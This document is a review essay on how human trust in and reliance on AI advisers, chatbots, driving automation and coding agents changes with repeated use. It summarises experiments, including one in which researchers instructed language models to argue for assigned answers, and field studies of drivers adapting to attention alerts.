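Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Development and Explainability*, followed 171 people who prepared for a short quiz on each of seven working days. A system called PLANT recommended which parts of a text to study. The researchers wrote the recommendations, but participants thought the system was automated. About half the participants got seven good recommendations. The others got a bad one on the fourth day, and some also got an explanation of what had gone wrong.

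Average trust on the first day was about 86 on a scale from 0 to 100. On the fourth day, it was 87 among people who received a good recommendation and 74 among those who received the bad one. On the fifth day, when the system was working again, trust was back up to 85 among people who had received an explanation and 80 among those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

No group in this study used a system that was usually wrong, so the results cannot show whether using such a system would have raised trust in it. The questionnaire also mixed trust with judgments of reliability, since participants estimated on one item the percentage of the time PLANT had performed exactly as instructed.

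In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Patricia Kahr and colleagues used a task in which the right answer is less obvious. People estimated the jail sentences in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from an AI model, which was highly accurate for some participants and inaccurate for others. Trust was higher with the accurate model and rose significantly over the 20 cases. The researchers report no such rise for the inaccurate model. People's reliance on the advice did not decrease as the cases went on.

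The journal version, *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), added a replication with similar results. It also found that people who trusted the advice in earlier cases tended to trust and rely on it in later ones, and that earlier reliance went with higher trust later. Self-perception would predict this second finding. But someone who followed good advice would also have had good reason to trust it more, and correlations between cases can't separate these two explanations.

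Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), reports an experiment with four delivery-planning sessions over two weeks. Across her studies, people became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, and she warns that this tolerance may not always be appropriate. Early experiences could also lead people to rely on a system too much or too little for a time. Familiarity may have caused the tolerance, but by then people also had a longer record of results to weigh against any new error.

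### Errors that are hard to see

The housing and quiz studies gave people good ways to find out that the aid was wrong. Ventura and colleagues never told their 418 participants whether the AI had classified a skin lesion correctly, so their experiment comes closer to testing exposure alone. Trust did not grow, with the average score on a trust questionnaire at 3.93 out of 5 before the 15 cases and 3.89 afterwards. Ratings of individual cases fell slightly over the series, but the fall was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for which introduction people had read.

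The researchers also found no sign that people's trust came to match the AI's accuracy more closely with experience. This is weak evidence, though, because their attempts to model calibration case by case failed. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration during the task, compared with about 3% for the introduction, and the researchers concluded that people had picked up on the quality of the predictions. But they measured calibration as the gap between trust and performance, which would differ between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

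In four experiments, reported in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified images with advice that they believed came from an AI. Some judged whether pictures were real or fake, while others sorted abstract figures by rules they did not know. The advice became much less accurate during one phase of the task. Peters and Scharlau expected trust to fall after this decline, but people reported more trust and less distrust than before. An instruction to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice did not change this, and it made people's classifications worse.

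Trust in the AI may have risen despite its errors because many people did not notice them, which is a simpler explanation than the errors themselves increasing trust. Someone who doesn't know the rules for sorting the figures is unlikely to be able to tell that the advice has got worse. Some people may also have expected the AI to be even less accurate. The task continued after the bad phase, so part of the rise could reflect a return to better advice.

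In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) tested an aid that people used in their real work, so the researchers could not control its accuracy. The tool told ride-hailing and food-delivery drivers when to work and how much they could expect to earn. The researchers varied only how it presented its estimates, for example as a single figure or a range. Of the 51 drivers who started, 33 completed seven days of use. After each day, drivers rated their trust in the tool and reported how their earnings compared with the estimate.

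Drivers trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it had predicted. In the researchers' model, trust started at 3.70 out of 5 for those days and 3.16 for days when earnings seemed short. Leaving aside the exact size of the gap in earnings, trust rose by about 0.13 points a day for the days when earnings seemed short and about 0.01 for the others.

Of these results, this one looks most like trust growing through use despite poor performance, but dropout could explain it. Eighteen drivers left before the end, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some may have done so instead of reporting lower trust. If the drivers who minded bad estimates left early, the seventh-day ratings would come from those who minded least. In interviews, some drivers also blamed inaccurate estimates on their own driving or on unpredictable demand, which would give them little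 reason to trust the tool less.

### Why failures move trust more, and early ones most

A single failure usually changes trust more than a single success does, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. In the quiz study, one bad recommendation left trust about 12 points lower than a good one did, while the good recommendations during the first few days had barely raised it.

People may give failures extra weight, but a user who weighs every result equally would show some asymmetry too. Suppose her estimate of an aid's reliability is *m*, based on *n* results. A success raises the estimate by

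(1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1)

and a failure lowers it by

*m*/(*n* + 1).

If *m* is 0.9, a failure moves the estimate nine times as far as a success. This is proportionate, because with an aid that is right nine times in ten, nine small rises and one large fall leave the estimate about where it was.

To show that people overreact to failures, a researcher has to compare the fall in trust with the fall that a simple count of results would produce. The fall in the quiz study was not especially large by this standard. One failure would lower an estimate of 0.86 by 0.12 if the estimate was based on about six results. People had seen three recommendations by the fourth day, so their initial trust would only have needed to carry the weight of about three more.

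By the same arithmetic, an early error lowers the estimate more than a late one because *n* is smaller. For the user who starts with four successes and one failure, a wrong first answer lowers her estimate from 0.80 to 0.67. If the first 12 answers are right and the next is wrong, that error lowers it from 0.94 to 0.89.

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tested this with 208 people, who judged 14 legal cases before and after getting advice from an algorithm. The algorithm made an error either early or late in the series. Trust fell significantly in both conditions, though less after the late error, and recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after the early error, and it also recovered. The researchers think that a run of good advice makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake, as the count also predicts.

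Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that a good first impression has a lasting advantage. People whose housing system was right only in the first session had higher average trust than people whose system was right only in the last. But the average covers ratings from all three sessions, which favours an early success even if people give it no special weight. A user who starts undecided and counts two results per session would estimate the system's reliability at 0.75, 0.50 and 0.38 if it was right only in the first session, and at 0.25, 0.17 and 0.38 if it was right only in the last. The average is much higher in the first case, although the final estimate is the same.

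A bad first session also did less lasting harm to trust than one would expect from such a count. When the system was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, trust rose after each good session. By the end of the week, this group's average trust did not differ significantly from that of groups whose one bad session came later. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that people may forgive early errors if a system seems to be learning. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

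In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the severity and timing of errors in a study of 364 people, using examples from military security and social media moderation. They found that trust depended on both, as well as on overall accuracy. A company could therefore raise trust in a product without improving it, for instance by ending a demonstration with its best results.

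### From short experiments to daily use

These experiments give good evidence that trust follows performance when people can see it. They are less informative about someone like the bookkeeper, who rarely checks.

| Experiment | Contact with the aid | Money at stake | How people could notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Six searches in three sessions | £0.25 for each correct house | By checking the house against the requirements |
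| Zafari and colleagues | Seven recommendations in seven working days | €0.50 for each correct quiz answer | By reading the full text or taking the quiz |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven days of use within two weeks | The driver's own earnings | By comparing earnings with the estimate |
| Ventura and colleagues | 15 cases in about half an hour | £1.50 for the best tenth at estimating accuracy | Only by judging the image and scores on the screen |

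Except for the gig drivers, people had little to lose by following bad advice. Low stakes could make them more forgiving, as Zafari and colleagues suggest for the quiz study. Low stakes could also make them check less than they would with their own tax return, so it is hard to tell in which direction the results are biased.

How easily people can see errors probably matters more. In the housing study, anyone who doubted a suggestion could check it in a few clicks. When checking is that easy, trust in a bad system has little chance to grow. Where errors were harder to see, trust stayed flat with the skin-lesion aid but rose with the image classifier. Another reason for caution is that people in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues missed far more failures when they had other tasks to handle, as most people who use an assistant at work do.

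Even seven days of use is too short to test habit properly, given the 66-day median that Lally and colleagues found. None of these studies compared light users with heavy ones, either. People tend to drop out of longer experiments. Zafari and colleagues first planned their study to run for seven weeks, with one quiz a week. In the pilot, 75 people started and 13 finished. The researchers then cut the study to seven days and changed how they paid participants.

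## Experiments with conversational AI assistants

A chatbot can give arguments for its answer, unlike an aid that flags a suitcase or recommends a house. Its fluent explanations can make a wrong answer sound right, although a longer exchange also gives people more chances to catch a contradiction. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on what people learn from repeated conversations with an assistant. They varied how often the assistant was right and, in three of the experiments, whether people were able to find out if it was right.

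### An assistant that is always right or always wrong

Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. People got only about half of the questions right. They then discussed five of them with "an advisor" and answered those five again. The conversations could last up to five minutes, but in Experiment 1 they averaged just over one. The advisor was a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in Experiments 1 to 3) that the researchers had instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for whichever answer they assigned.

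During the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In every group, it agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed with it twice. People who get no feedback tend to judge advisers by how often the advisers agree with them, but here the rate of agreement gave no clue to the assistant's accuracy. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded who switched to its answer.

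| Share who switched in the fifth conversation | Assistant right so far | Right half the time | Wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant with the good record more often. Fewer people switched in Experiment 3 because they had answered the fifth question correctly and with great confidence, so the assistant had to persuade them to give up a right answer. In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one they were unsure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Experiments 1 and 2 used different students at different times, which might have explained the contrast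 between their results, but Experiment 3 randomly assigned its 420 students to feedback or no feedback.

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. In Experiment 3, the assistant that had been wrong four times did slightly better than the one that had been right four times. Only 97 people took part in that comparison, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points in favour of the good assistant to 30 points in favour of the bad one. The good assistant may therefore have had a modest advantage, but one far smaller than the 46 points it had with feedback.

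In the early conversations of Experiment 3, among people who received no feedback and whom the assistant was trying to persuade, it succeeded with 81% when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Many people therefore resisted the assistant when it was wrong, but they were no warier of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, learning from results requires users both to notice an error and to count it against the assistant, and they may not do the second without confirmation that the assistant was wrong.

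People resist false claims better when they know more, or think they do. Across all four experiments, people who were 90% confident in their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one, compared with about one point for people who were 50% confident. The bookkeeper asks about tax rules because she doesn't know them, so she is more like the less confident group.

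Ratings at the end of the session distinguished between the assistants slightly more than behaviour did. In Experiment 2, people without feedback rated the assistant that was always right 3.0 on a seven-point scale of how often it was wrong. They rated both the assistant that was right half the time and the one that was never right 4.0. In Experiment 1, where people got feedback, they rated the assistant that was never right only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still took its advice in the last conversation.

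### High reliance from the first conversation

Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the assistant was high from the start. They had expected people to be wary at first and to defer to the assistant once it had a good record. In Experiment 2, where nobody got feedback, reliance did not change systematically over the first four conversations in any group. The researchers conclude that trust in these assistants "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained".

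Part of that early reliance probably came from the arguments rather than from trust in the source. Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line answer labelled as coming from an AI assistant. In the groups with feedback, about 30% of people who disagreed with the first such hint switched to its answer. After a first conversation, the figure was 74% for the assistant that was right and 61% for the one that was wrong. People who are convinced by an assistant's explanation are relying on it, but they may not have trusted it much beforehand.

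The finding that reliance did not rise also calls for some caution, because each person had only two early conversations in which the assistant disagreed with them. But as in the three-session housing study, a sizeable familiarity effect should have started to show after even a few conversations.

The one exception was in Experiment 3, among people who got no feedback and whose assistant was always right. The share it persuaded rose from 65% in the first conversation to 100% in the fourth. The 100% figure comes from only 18 conversations, however, and the share was 38% in the fifth conversation, which had the harder question. Even if the rise was real, exposure probably didn't cause it, because people whose assistant was always wrong had as many conversations and showed no such rise.

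Longer conversations were also no more persuasive than shorter ones in Experiments 3 and 4, and in Experiment 2 people who exchanged more messages were slightly less likely to switch. This is weak evidence against an effect of exposure, because people who resist an argument may keep the conversation going.

### Human advisers, and what five conversations can show

Experiment 4 compared the AI with human advisers. The 263 decision-makers came from an online panel and had an average age of 37, and all of them received feedback. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, and both kinds of adviser had to defend an assigned answer. The researchers did not tell people which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

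Across all five conversations, people chose the answer their adviser had argued for 83% of the time when the adviser was an AI and 65% of the time when it was a human. In the first conversation, before either had any record, the figures were 83% and 50% among people who disagreed with their adviser. That gap could reflect initial trust in AI, but the AI's messages were also about four times as long and contained far more mathematics. By the fifth conversation, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see past results as a better guide to future ones for a machine than for a person. They also suggest that the human advisers may have explained even right answers badly, and so got less credit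 for them.

The researchers also tested whether a good record raised reliance above its starting level. In the planned comparison, reliance on the AI rose from 83% to 90%, which was not a significant increase. That comparison was not quite fair, because the AI mostly argued for true answers in the early conversations, which are easier to defend, but argued for a false answer about half the time in the last one. The researchers later added a better-matched comparison, in which the rise from 74% to 90% was just significant, but another version found no significant increase. Repeated confirmation may therefore increase reliance somewhat, as one would expect if people learn from results.

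Experiments 1 to 3 used students at one American university. Experiment 4 used older participants but had no group without feedback. Participants earned no money for right answers, so they may have given in more easily than they would on a question about their own taxes. The assistant also argued for answers it had not chosen, which is unusual. Ordinary assistants make mistakes unintentionally and often agree with the user, so their errors may be harder to notice.

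People in these experiments either saw the correct answer at once or never saw it. Most users get feedback after a delay, such as a letter from the tax office six months later, and may no longer remember which answer it concerns. Jones and colleagues accept that hundreds of conversations over months or years could have very different effects from five in one sitting.

### Five days of relationship advice

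A longer experiment at Google DeepMind had nearly the opposite result. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the effects of personalisation. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, covering topics such as setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. One group's chatbot kept no information between days, another's had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile drawn from a questionnaire. The researchers analysed data from the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

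Personalisation had little effect on most ratings, but the number of sessions had more. In every group, people rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful as the days went by. They also felt closer to it, as measured by which of seven pictures they chose to represent their relationship with it. They agreed more strongly that they would act on the advice it had given them that day ("advice uptake"). Ratings of how appropriately the chatbot behaved stayed about the same.

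| Rating | Average change per session, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.19 |
| Competence | 0.15 |
| Usefulness | 0.12 |
| Advice uptake | 0.08 |
| Appropriateness | 0.00 |

These effects are small, and they look larger than they would in most studies because Akbulut and colleagues divided each change by the variation left after their model accounted for stable differences between people. On the more usual measure, which includes those differences, rated competence rose by roughly a third of a standard deviation from the first day to the fifth.

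Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rises to "repeated exposure", meaning that the ratings depended on the number of sessions rather than on personalisation. Mere exposure is a different claim, because it would require trust to rise whatever the quality of the advice. The experiment could not test this because every group used a capable chatbot and nobody measured how good its advice was. If the advice was helpful, participants had five good experiences in five sessions, and they could have tried some of the advice between sessions and seen whether it worked.

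The experiment also had no unexposed group, such as people who answered the same questions on the first and fifth days without using the chatbot in between. This makes it hard to rule out that participants simply got used to the rating scales or gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The topic also changed each day, apparently in the same order for everyone, from a "blueprint" for an ideal relationship on the first day to a plan for a conversation the person needed to have on the last. A chatbot may well seem more useful for planning the conversation.

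Some of the results look like an effect of familiarity. Relative to how much each rating varied, closeness rose more than competence. People also became more accepting of others sharing intimate information with an AI or being friends with one, and these attitudes shifted more than their acceptance of asking it for advice. If they had only been learning how good the advice was, one might expect their acceptance of asking for advice to have shifted more. Ratings also rose about as fast in the group whose chatbot started afresh every day, so the chatbot did not have to improve for them to rise. However, people did not come to find the chatbot's behaviour more appropriate, as they should have if familiarity had improved their view of it in general.

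After the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to act on its advice than people with the plain one. The researchers think a chatbot that seems to know the user too soon may put people off. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile caught up over the five days. Unease that fades when nothing bad happens is very close to Zajonc's explanation for the mere-exposure effect. It would better explain how people overcome initial reluctance than how they come to trust a system too much.

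All of these measures are self-reports. The study also included one behavioural test, in which people listed uses for a paperclip with help from an AI that suggested some impossible ones. But they took the test only once, after the last session, so it cannot show whether overreliance grew with use.

### Trust from one message to the next

Trust can also rise within a single session. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote a short argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before sending each new message, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them in the task. Trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per message, or about half a point over a typical session of four or five messages. Their confidence that they could complete the essay alone fell at about the same rate.

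Trust was stable for 76.5% of people and ended at least two points higher than it began for 15.6%. Those whose trust increased had started at 4.0 on average, and those whose trust was stable had started at about 6.0. Experience may have made doubtful people more trusting, but some of this pattern comes from the scale, since nobody who starts at 6 or 7 can rise by two points. Someone who gives an unusually low first rating will also tend to give a higher one next time, even if her opinion hasn't changed. In addition, the starting question was about language models and academic writing in general, while the later ones were about this model and this essay.

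Park and colleagues explain the rise as a kind of learning. An essay has no correct answer, and judging a revision takes effort, so people go by how fluent it sounds and treat each fluent paragraph as a success. They are like the user in the earlier example, who counts every unnoticed error as a right answer. This explanation gives fluency a larger role than it had in the eBay experiment, where easy names raised trust immediately but seeing them again did not. If people count every polished paragraph as new evidence that the model is good, fluent writing could keep raising their trust as they use the model.

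The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, in which trust did not grow over 15 cases and calibration showed no sign of improving, makes ratings like these harder to interpret. For each case, people separately rated how much they trusted the AI's prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.87), so most participants apparently did not distinguish trusting a prediction from thinking it correct. A rise in rated trust may therefore reflect a rise in judged reliability, and asking people about trust may not reveal whether it came before that judgment.

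Ventura and colleagues also used one of the five introductions to warn people about the system's weaknesses, showing that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction. People who saw this warning rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples, but their ratings did not differ consistently from those of people who saw the other introductions. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions had no detectable effect.

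### One assistant, several tasks

The bookkeeper uses the same chatbot for letters, spreadsheets and tax, so she may come to trust it on tax because it writes letters well. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much trust carries over like this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people do three tasks, in random order, with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. They had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. They also estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

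People carried part of their estimate of the chatbot's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. At that rate, if the bookkeeper thought the chatbot was right about letters 90% of the time instead of 60%, her starting estimate for tax would be about 9 points higher, before the chatbot had answered any tax questions.

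The researchers consider it irrational to carry beliefs over between unrelated tasks. That seems too strict for a user who doesn't know how the assistant works, since a system that is good at one task may also be good at another, although this wasn't true in the experiment. Some of the carry-over may reflect lasting differences between people, because an optimist will give high estimates for every task, but the effect remained when Biswas and colleagues allowed for such differences in their model.

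Within each task, people's estimates moved in the right direction but too slowly. For comparison, the researchers used the same kind of count as in the earlier examples, in which the *t*-th result should change a person's belief by

(result − current belief) / (*S* + *t*)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *S* is the weight of the starting belief, the *a* + *b* of the earlier formula. To find *S* for each person, they asked beforehand what she would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. People then moved only about half as far as the formula required. Suppose a user starts at 80% with a weight of 5. A wrong first answer should lower her estimate to 67%, but at half speed it would fall only to 73%.

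People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate, and less often when they were more confident in themselves. Before any results were in, each extra point on a five-point scale of general tendency to trust automation went with an estimate about 8 points higher.

Smaller studies also suggest that trust carries over only partly from one task to another. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), people watched a robot succeed or fail at one task and then rated how much they would trust it with others. Their trust changed most for similar tasks and a little for different ones. The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) used one AI agent for five tasks and trusted it least with email, where they strongly preferred to approve its actions first. They seem to have been reacting to the consequences of a mistake, because a sent email can't be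 taken back.

### Why ratings rose when reliance did not

Jones and colleagues found no general rise in reliance over five conversations without feedback, but Akbulut and colleagues found small rises in several ratings over five conversations about relationships. The other experiments help to choose between several possible reasons for this difference.

| Experiment | Contact | How people could judge the answers | What changed with use |
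|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, no feedback | Five short conversations in one sitting | From what they already knew | No general rise in reliance |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five conversations over five days | By how the advice sounded, or by trying it | Small rises in most ratings |
| Park and colleagues | Four or five messages while writing an essay | By reading the text | Small rise in rated trust |
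| Ventura and colleagues | 15 cases in about half an hour | From the image and scores on the screen | No rise in rated trust |
| Biswas and colleagues | 30 rounds over three tasks | From the correct answer after each round | Estimates followed results, slowly |

Jones and colleagues measured participants' behaviour, while the DeepMind trial relied on their ratings. The two can differ. In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 2, participants thought the good assistant made fewer errors than the bad one but followed it no more. Of the ratings that rose in the DeepMind trial, advice uptake was the closest to behaviour and rose the least, so actual behaviour might have changed even less. But Jones and colleagues asked for ratings only once, at the end, so it is unknown whether their participants' ratings would also have risen.

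The studies also differed in length of contact, but this doesn't distinguish those where trust rose from those where it did not. Participants in both experiments had five conversations, but at the average length in Experiment 1 these add up to about six minutes, compared with well over an hour of relationship advice. Several days also give people time to think about advice or act on it. But trust rose among the essay writers in less than an hour, and in the quiz study described earlier it barely rose over several working days of good recommendations.

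The kind of question fits the results better. Trust rose with relationship advice and essay writing, where there is no correct answer and people can hardly catch the assistant being wrong. It did not rise with the science questions or the skin lesions, which have correct answers, although nobody revealed them. People may have doubted some of the assistant's answers and so not counted them all as successes. The image-classification experiments by Peters and Scharlau are an exception, because trust rose even though the images had correct answers. The studies also differ in other ways. For example, the assistant in the science experiments kept contradicting people, while the relationship chatbot was instructed to collaborate and let the user lead.

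Reliance may also have failed to rise in some of Jones and colleagues' experiments because it started high, but that cannot explain all their results. In Experiment 4, 83% of people followed the AI in the first conversation, which left little room for an increase, whereas average closeness in the DeepMind trial was only about 4.2 out of 7. In Experiment 2, however, an assistant arguing for a wrong answer persuaded just 54% of people in the first conversation, and reliance still did not rise. In Experiment 3, people who got one-line hints followed fewer than a third of the hints they disagreed with, and without feedback that share did not rise over the first four hints.

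These experiments cannot show how trust formed when it was already high at the start. The essay writers had all used a language model in the month before their experiment, and many of the students had probably used ChatGPT for years. If their trust had grown through use, most of that growth would have happened before the experiments began.

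## Records of people supervising cars and coding agents

Many people supervise systems that usually work every day, such as a car that steers itself or an AI agent that runs commands on a programmer's computer. The driver still has to watch the road, and the programmer still has to stop the agent from deleting the wrong files. Researchers have filmed drivers over several weeks, and Anthropic has published data on how people supervise its coding agent over hundreds of sessions. Most of these records show what people did rather than how much they trusted the system.

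### A month with a car that steers

Partial driving automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, with lane centring, which steers. The driver has to pay attention throughout and take over when the system can't handle a situation. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 and filmed them driving. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the car's partial automation, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when they drove manually.

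The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that ran the trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later corrected its figures because of errors in coding the video. The corrected version of *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The figure of 17 probably compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, because a later analysis of the same ten drivers gives 17 for that comparison and about 10 for the change over the month. Both comparisons start from a very low rate. With Pilot Assist on, drivers had both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two.

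The later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. It covers only highway driving and counts drivers as distracted when they were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects. Each pair of figures below gives the result for the first two weeks, then for the last two.

| Group | Hours analysed with Pilot Assist | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Distracted driving by hand | Both hands off with Pilot Assist |
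|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 0.5%, then 6.2% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 0.1%, then 0.0% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 1.5%, then 2.0% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when they drove by hand, but in the last two weeks they were more distracted with it. This fits the idea that people are wary of a new system and relax as it keeps working. But the evidence for the change comes from very little footage. Group B's later figure is based on about 36 minutes of driving among ten people, and group A's hands-off driving in the last two weeks adds up to less than four minutes. In group A, the overall rise in distraction could be due to chance, although the rise in hands-off driving was statistically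 significant.

Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its drivers had newer software and did more of their commuting on highways. They may also have begun with more trust, because their training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limitations. They also used Pilot Assist far more, for about two hours each in the footage analysed from the first two weeks, compared with 10 to 15 minutes each in the other groups. If drivers relax after the first 15 minutes of use, group C would have done so within days, and a comparison of two-week periods would miss it. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) also suggest that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may have sped up the change.

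Drivers used the automation less in the second half of the month, though growing trust should perhaps have led them to use it more. Reagan and colleagues think that some drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then decided against it. The later footage would then come mostly from drivers who liked it, and average distraction could rise even if no individual driver had changed. Drivers may also have got used to the borrowed car and its cameras, since group C became more distracted when driving by hand too. That explanation doesn't work for group B, whose drivers were, if anything, less distracted when driving by hand by the end.

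### Learning when the alarm goes off

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by sensing the force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a small icon and a flashing light. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

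The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 alerts. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of alerts that stopped at the first stage rose by 26%, while the rate that went further fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond before the alarm got worse. In the seconds around first-stage alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and drivers looked away from the road more. When an alert began, they put their hands back on the wheel about as quickly as before, but when it ended, they took them off about a second sooner.

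Some of this change could come from drivers learning to avoid false alarms, but hands-off driving also seems to have increased. In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts but had not moved it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, this was true of only 43%. Having fewer of these false alarms would raise the share of alerts that involved hands-off driving, even if drivers did no more of it. But combining these shares with the alert rates gives roughly 50 alerts per 1,000 miles that began with both hands off in the first week, and roughly 190 in the fourth.

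The alerts taught drivers how long they could take their hands off the wheel, which is different from learning how well Autopilot steers. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if a car trains people to think paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do just that. The drivers must have trusted the steering somewhat to let go at all, but they could have let go more often without coming to think it more reliable.

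Drivers also differed a great deal. Four of the 14 were locked out of Autopilot, and one of them had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign that lockouts deter misuse, but with so few drivers, the drop mainly reflects a change in one person.

### Trust ratings over repeated drives

The IIHS trials infer trust from behaviour, but Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) asked drivers about it directly in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. Fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply at first, levelled off after the fifth drive (about three and a half hours at the wheel) and did not fall afterwards.

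Trust clearly rose with use on real roads here, but the cruise control was presumably working well for most of that time, so this case doesn't separate the effect of exposure from that of performance. A simulator experiment in Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, comes closer. In it, 51 people drove 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, all with an identical cruise control that failed in certain situations. One group had read a correct description of the system, another had read an idealised one that left out the problems, and a third had read about extra problems that never occurred.

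Trust grew steadily among drivers given the correct description. It also grew among drivers whose description listed too many problems, though it started lower. Among drivers given the idealised description, trust fell over the three drives and did not recover.

All three groups had the same amount of exposure to the same faulty system, so exposure alone cannot explain why trust rose in two groups and fell in the third. The results make more sense if people compare a system's performance with what they expected. The drivers with the idealised description met more problems than they expected, and the over-warned drivers met fewer. The rise in trust among the correctly informed drivers, who met the faults they had read about, is harder to explain. They may have found those faults easy to handle, or familiarity may have increased their trust.

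Drivers also did a visual task on a screen during each drive. Those with the correct description did less of it when they approached a situation the cruise control might not handle. Those with the idealised description learned to do the same after encountering the problem once, even as their trust fell. But over-warned drivers were already less alert in the second drive, because the problems they had read about had not occurred. Similarly, on the road, drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about in the manual but never encountered. People who learn from results may therefore stop watching for a failure because it is rare.

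### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each of these actions by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. According to Anthropic, users average 20 hours a week with it.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the time between the agent starting work and stopping, typically about 45 seconds.

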